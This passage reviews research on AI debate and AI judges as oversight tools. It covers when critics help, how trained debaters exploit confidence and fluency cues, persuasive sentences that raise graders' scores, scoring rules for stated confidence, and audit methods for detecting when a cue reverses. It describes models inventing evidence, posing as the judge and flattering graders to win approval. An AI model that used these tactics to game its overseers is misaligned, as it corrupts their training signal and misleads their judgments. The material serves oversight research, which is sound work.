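A critic also needs to know something the judge doesn't. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's advantage over the judge in classifying answers predicted when debate would help. The judge's general ability didn't, nor did the gap between the critic's skill at solving problems and at checking them. When the judge can already classify almost every solution correctly, as in the easier maths problems, an honest critic has little to add and may gain more from sounding harsh.

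A judge's score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work when models train against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before their verdict with judges that don't. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed almost equally well with a stronger judge on existing answers, but they didn't work equally well when models trained against them. A fixed test contains the mistakes and styles that models already produce, and training can lead to new ones.

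Studies disagree most sharply over whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic did about as well as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver.

A likely reason is that best-of-N chooses among drafts the original model could already write, separately for each question, while reinforcement learning can gradually teach the model tactics it almost never used before. The model can then use the same tactic on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than gains in mathematics did. A fixed critic may handle 50 ordinary drafts and still fail against a solver that has learned over thousands of attempts what gets past it.

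### Whether anyone measured the cue

Each of these experiments provides some evidence about style, but none measured how well expressed confidence or fluency distinguished correct from incorrect arguments before and after optimisation. They therefore don't show whether either cue weakened, disappeared or reversed.

| Experiment | Evidence on style | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations and word counts for debaters of different strengths | Correct against wrong side, and any score for confidence |
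| Wen and colleagues | Readability of wrong programs before and after training, and descriptions of arguments | The same change in correct outputs |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Quotations and repetition during training | Correct against wrong side |
| Kenton and colleagues | Descriptions of tone, and the frequency of comments posing as the judge | Frequency in correct and wrong solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Descriptions and examples of critiques | Any count of style features |

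A fall in judges' accuracy doesn't show that confidence or fluency became a less reliable sign of correctness. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to answer questions about passages invented more convincing evidence, and people could have accepted more of its wrong answers for that reason alone. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, consultants' wrong arguments gained more approval than their correct ones, but this doesn't show that the wrong arguments came to sound more confident. A more emphatic style doesn't show that confidence has become a sign of error either, since correct arguments may have become just as emphatic.

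Wen and colleagues came closest to testing whether training made readability a better sign of correctness, because they scored the readability of programs from before and after training. Readability would have become a better sign if wrong programs became harder to read while correct ones stayed readable, but no better or even worse if both became equally hard to read. The reported scores for wrong programs fit either possibility.

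The missing measurement would need little new training. Researchers who have saved versions of a solver from the start, peak and end of a run could have each version write several solutions to each of the same problems. For each version, they could keep the problems with both correct and wrong solutions, then ask raters who don't know the answers which solutions sound surer. Comparing solutions to the same problem matters even more here than when measuring a single version, because training changes which problems the solver gets right. For debaters with assigned sides, the same raters could compare the two speeches in each debate at every stage of training.

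## Choosing how much weight to give style, and checking it

None of the training experiments measured whether tone remained valid evidence of correctness, so anyone designing a judge has to choose how much weight to give style without knowing how reliable it will be. The right weight depends partly on how the verdicts will be used.

Some judges only read finished transcripts. A housing official who uses an AI debate to settle the lease dispute can't change how the debaters write, so the official should give confidence and fluency as much weight as labelled debates by the same models support. If the side that sounds surer is right in 60% of close cases, the official should treat it as 60% likely to be right when the case is close.

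When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, any weight the judge gives to style gives the debaters an incentive to change their style. A weight that was accurate at first can become inaccurate as the debaters adapt to it. The official can face the same problem, because the developers may have trained the debaters on a judge with similar tastes.

### Letting the judge read freely

A judge who reads the speeches as written keeps all the information in them, including honest hedges. But the judge then weighs style by habit, sometimes heavily, without anyone having chosen how much it should count.

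In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 legal disputes that had divided appeal judges. Twenty AI judge set-ups then decided cases in which a different model argued each side. Every model argued both sides equally often, so each model would have won about half its cases if the choice of advocate had made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

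An advocate can win by finding better points or by presenting the same points better. To separate the two, the experimenters sometimes gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates were losing for lack of good points, the summary should have helped them catch up, but for most judges the average gap between advocates barely changed. Presentation therefore seems to matter a lot, though it includes logical structure, which a judge has good reason to value.

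These disputes had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether presentation led the judges astray.

### Telling the judge to ignore style

Instructing judges to ignore style takes little effort and leaves the hedges in place for those who can use them properly, but judges don't reliably follow the instruction.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 AI judges to score maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. Adding persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics raised average scores by up to 8%, and larger models weren't much more resistant. Prompts meant to counter the persuasion removed only part of the effect.

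Some of these sentences went beyond style by making false claims, such as that an expert had checked the solution. Flattering the judge is closer to a pure style cue. It raised scores in 16 of the 24 combinations of judge and test set, by an average of only 1.2% in those cases. Appeals to the judge's own past assessments raised scores in 22, by an average of 3.6%.

Judges also need to check what the debaters claim, and instructions don't guarantee that either. Elasky and colleagues told their judges not to "simply trust" either side and to trace each program on an example themselves. They then reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked anything itself.

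| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that debate helped | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal concluded in a later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that even the gains from debate probably came largely from judges rubber-stamping a critic that was usually right. The gpt-oss judge's recall, a measure of how often it classified solutions correctly, was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Rubber-stamping may not explain the whole difference, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions.

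Telling a judge to be sceptical can make it less accurate. Elasky and colleagues removed the passages that told judges to distrust a solution's author and demand proof. When judges saw only the solution, the removal raised one Qwen judge's score from 0.66 to 0.75 on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The same removal lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because the passages had helped that model format its verdicts. In one transcript, a judge told to find its own counterexample invented a bug in a correct program and overruled both debaters. Anyone using such instructions should test them on the judge they plan to use.

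People might not do much better. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer exam questions and say in words how sure they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models. In a separate task, people saw the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers often enough to run a high risk of accepting errors.

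Hedges made people more cautious, but bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A person told to beware of emphatic language might therefore still put too much trust in a plain statement such as "Clause 9 forbids subletting". The study didn't test warnings, so it doesn't show how much a warning would help.

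Elasky and colleagues suggest a more specific instruction, asking the judge to name the strongest check that would distinguish the two sides' accounts. In the lease dispute, that check would be reading the amendment. They haven't tested this instruction, but a judge can follow it without working out which of its impressions came from style.

### Controlling what reaches the judge

Rewriting both speeches in neutral prose before the judge reads them prevents the judge from rewarding their original tone, whereas a judge told to ignore tone might still reward it. Training is therefore less likely to reinforce that tone. But rewriting also removes any useful information in the tone, and it may change the claims, especially hedged ones.

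If people trust plain statements most, rewriting arguments plainly may make them trust every argument more. In a debate both sides would gain that trust, but in a consultancy the judge might accept more wrong answers. Debaters trained through the editor could also learn to invent precise details, which the editor would keep because they look like content.

A developer can instead restrict what the debaters write. Word limits have helped in several experiments, and a fixed format for claims and quotations could help more. The debater still chooses its own words, so no editor can distort them. But when one feature is restricted, training leads debaters to rely more on others, as when critics with a word limit turned to bold type. A ban on hedging also stops debaters from expressing real uncertainty. Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree with a solution and letting judges conclude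 that neither side has supported its case.

Regressing correctness on content and style in labelled cases is the only one of these options meant to give tone as much weight as it deserves as evidence. The fitted weight works well for the official with finished transcripts, provided the labelled debates resemble the real ones. When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, however, more training may change the debaters so that the weight no longer applies to them.

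### Scoring stated confidence

The remaining option is to penalise false confidence during training. Debaters would state a probability for each answer or claim, and training would score those probabilities against what turned out to be true.

The penalty has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true chance that it is right. One such rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table shows what happens to a model with a 70% chance of being right.

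| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the difference is essential. Without it, a model that is right 70% of the time would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would learn to claim certainty.

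A model scored on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore trains models on correctness and calibration together, where calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and training subtracts the Brier penalty. A model with chance *p* of being right then earns *p*² points on average if it states *p*, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right.

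Some proper rules leave the loophole open. The logarithmic rule's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%, which earns zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) accordingly notes that the proof behind this kind of training covers a particular class of scoring rules.

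*ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to each confidence level it could state, and proves that a model scores best when it always picks the level closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

All of this concerns models answering questions for themselves, but a debater is also rewarded for winning. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and each extra 10 percentage points of stated confidence raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If training subtracts an ordinary Brier penalty, the debater does best by overstating its confidence by 25 percentage points. A debater that is 55% sure will state 80%, and one that is at least 75% sure will state 100%. Multiplying the penalty by five reduces the overstatement to 5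 percentage points. A judge who knows the size of the overstatement can subtract it, unless the debater states 100%.

Scoring the percentages also requires known answers. If the developer scores them against the judge's verdicts instead, the debaters learn to predict the judge. A debater assigned an answer it thinks is wrong would also have to argue for that answer and then give it, say, a 10% chance. And a speech can sound certain even when its percentage is honest, so the judge might need a neutral rewrite of the argument with the percentage attached.

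### The case for a reduced weight

Frankel and Kartik show why a judge should give tone less weight than the data seem to justify when that weight affects how debaters behave. In their model, the judge wants to estimate debaters' natural confidence as accurately as possible, but debaters exaggerate more as the judge gives tone more weight.

In their numerical example, natural confidence and the ability to exaggerate vary equally and are unrelated. If the judge ignores tone, nobody exaggerates, and the weight that best fits the data is 1. When the judge adopts that weight, exaggeration makes tone less reliable, and the best-fitting weight falls to 0.5. At 0.5 there is less exaggeration, so the best-fitting weight rises to 0.8. Repeating this leads to about 0.68, the weight that best fits the data it produces.

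But 0.68 isn't the best weight. The table shows the judge's average squared error under each policy, calculated from the paper's equations on the assumption that the judge corrects for the average exaggeration.

| Policy | Weight | Error because exaggeration blurs the signal | Error from a weight that doesn't fit the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore tone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
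| Keep the original weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because the fit is best at 0.68 and changes slowly nearby. It also immediately reduces exaggeration, which makes the signal clearer. In this example, keeping the weight at 0.68 is as bad as ignoring tone altogether.

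The judge has to commit to the lower weight in advance. When the judge uses a weight of 0.59, the resulting debates would support a weight of 0.74, so a judge who looks only at the latest debates will be tempted to raise it, which would bring exaggeration back. A developer who refits the weight after every round of training raises it automatically. Commitment also achieves little if the debaters mostly learn from other judges. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that a single college cannot discourage students from studying to the test by giving scores less weight.

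When the ability to exaggerate is unrelated to natural confidence, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the one that re-estimation settles on, although both approach zero as exaggeration gets easier. Commitment can help much more when the least confident debaters are the best at faking confidence. If the judge values the ability to exaggerate, the best weight can instead be higher than the re-estimated one.

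These numbers can't be applied directly to a debate. The judge wants to know who is correct, and if natural confidence is no evidence of that, the right weight is zero. If the judge must name a winner, any positive weight on tone, however small, also decides an exact tie in favour of the surer side, a problem the model doesn't have. To weaken the incentive to sound sure, the judge could give each side points in proportion to the probability that it is correct, or let tone decide only some ties.

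Frankel and Kartik also suggest cutting the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history than on how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate. In debate, this favours quotations that software has verified over an emphatic tone.

### The break-even chance

The choice depends on how likely the cue is to still be valid. In the earlier example, following the more confident debater in tied cases gained 3 percentage points of accuracy while the cue was valid and lost 3 once it had reversed. If *v* is the chance that the cue is still valid, the expected gain is 3*v* − 3(1 − *v*) points, which is positive only when *v* is above one half.

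A stronger reversal means *v* must be higher for the cue to be worth using. If the honest debater sounds surer in only 20% of ties, then in 1,000 debates with 300 ties, following tone gets 60 ties right, while a coin flip would get 150. That is a loss of 9 percentage points, so the cue is worth using only if *v* is above 9/(3 + 9), or 75%.

| Honest debater surer in ties after reversal | Points lost | Chance of validity needed |
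|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 50% |
| 30% | 6 | 67% |
| 20% | 9 | 75% |

A cue that is no longer valid may be useless rather than reversed, and following a useless cue does no worse than flipping a coin. Suppose the cue has a 40% chance of being valid, which would gain the judge 3 points, a 40% chance of being useless, and a 20% chance of being reversed, which would lose 3 points. The expected gain is 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points, so the judge should use the cue even though it is probably no longer valid.

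A developer who uses a judge's verdicts as rewards should assume a larger loss than the accuracy figures show. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Using the cue also makes reversal more likely, so the developer can't estimate *v* from a period when the judge ignored tone.

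Monitoring lowers the minimum *v* required, because a developer who notices a reversal can stop using the cue. If the developer catches a 3-point reversal a quarter of the way through the period, the average loss falls to 0.75 points, and the cue is worth using whenever *v* is above 20%.

### Monitoring the cue

Monitoring needs an audit set, a collection of questions with known answers that the developer keeps out of training. Each checkpoint, or saved version of the debaters, writes new speeches on these questions, because old speeches show only how earlier versions wrote.

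Raters who don't know the answers record which side sounds surer, and comparing their ratings with the correct answers gives the cue's AUROC within questions. The developer records the judge's error rate overall, when the surer side is right, and when it is wrong. If the judge errs more often when the surer side is wrong, it may be relying on tone. The developer can test this by running the judge on the same speeches rewritten in a neutral style.

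If the AUROC falls towards 0.5, the developer should drop the cue, even if the judge's error rate hasn't risen yet. If the error rate rises while the AUROC holds steady, the debaters have probably found another way to mislead the judge, such as inventing quotations, and dropping the cue won't fix that.

It helps to set the rule for dropping the cue before training starts, because a developer who has put work into the cue will find reasons to keep it. One possible rule uses tone only while the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC is above 0.5. With 400 close debates and no ties in the tone scores, the honest debater would have to sound surer in at least 220 for tone to pass. A useless cue would pass about 3% of the time, and a cue that is right 60% of the time would fail about 2% of the time.

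If only 30% of debates are close on content, the audit set needs more than 1,300 debates to include 400 close ones. Frequent testing also produces flukes. Over 20 checkpoints with fresh questions each time, the good cue would fail the test at least once in about 30% of training runs. A developer could accept these failures, since dropping a valid cue loses 3 points and keeping a reversed one may lose more. Restoring the cue after a single good result would be riskier.

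For debates with a critic, Elasky and colleagues also recommend testing before deployment whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, using a small labelled sample of the real task. They found that this advantage predicted when debate helped.

### How an audit can mislead

Developers tend to build audit sets from easy questions, because they can be sure of the answers. On these questions, the honest debater often has decisive evidence and sounds confident because of it, while its opponent struggles. This may not hold for hard questions, where the judge most needs help.

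Suppose 80% of the audit questions are easy and the honest debater sounds surer in 70% of those, but in only 40% of the hard ones. Overall it sounds surer in 64% of debates, which easily passes the test. But if the real questions are mostly hard, the debater who sounds surer will more often be the dishonest one, and a judge who relies on this cue will be misled. Reporting the results by difficulty would reveal the problem, as long as the audit includes enough hard questions. Experts can settle some of these at great expense, and the answers to others, such as forecasts or pending court cases, will become known later.

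The labels can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, an automated review flagged 57% of them for problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. Random labeling mistakes move a cue's measured accuracy toward 50%. With 10% of labels wrong, a cue that is right 60% of the time appears right 58% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time appears right 42%. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the tests reject an unusual but correct program, the audit counts a confident defense of that program as an error.

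A judge that style has fooled may report high confidence, because a persuasive style works by making the judge surer. Watching for a fall in the judge's confidence could therefore miss the problem, though it would take much less work than collecting labels. In one transcript from Elasky and colleagues, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed to that exact case. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

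A judge's confidence can be evidence that a verdict is correct. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than their other verdicts. The evidence from AI judges is less encouraging. When copies of the same model deliberated as a panel, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, even when the judges with the correct answer had started out more confident. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer.

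A judge's confidence may therefore help to separate its safer verdicts from its riskier ones on a given day, but fail to show that its verdicts have all become less reliable since last month. Without a critic, the judge in the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues approved more and more solutions as its verdicts became less useful. A developer can learn more by comparing the judge's confidence with its accuracy on the audit set at every checkpoint. If the judge's reported confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls from 88% to 75%, the developer needs the labels to detect the drop, because the confidence figures haven't changed.
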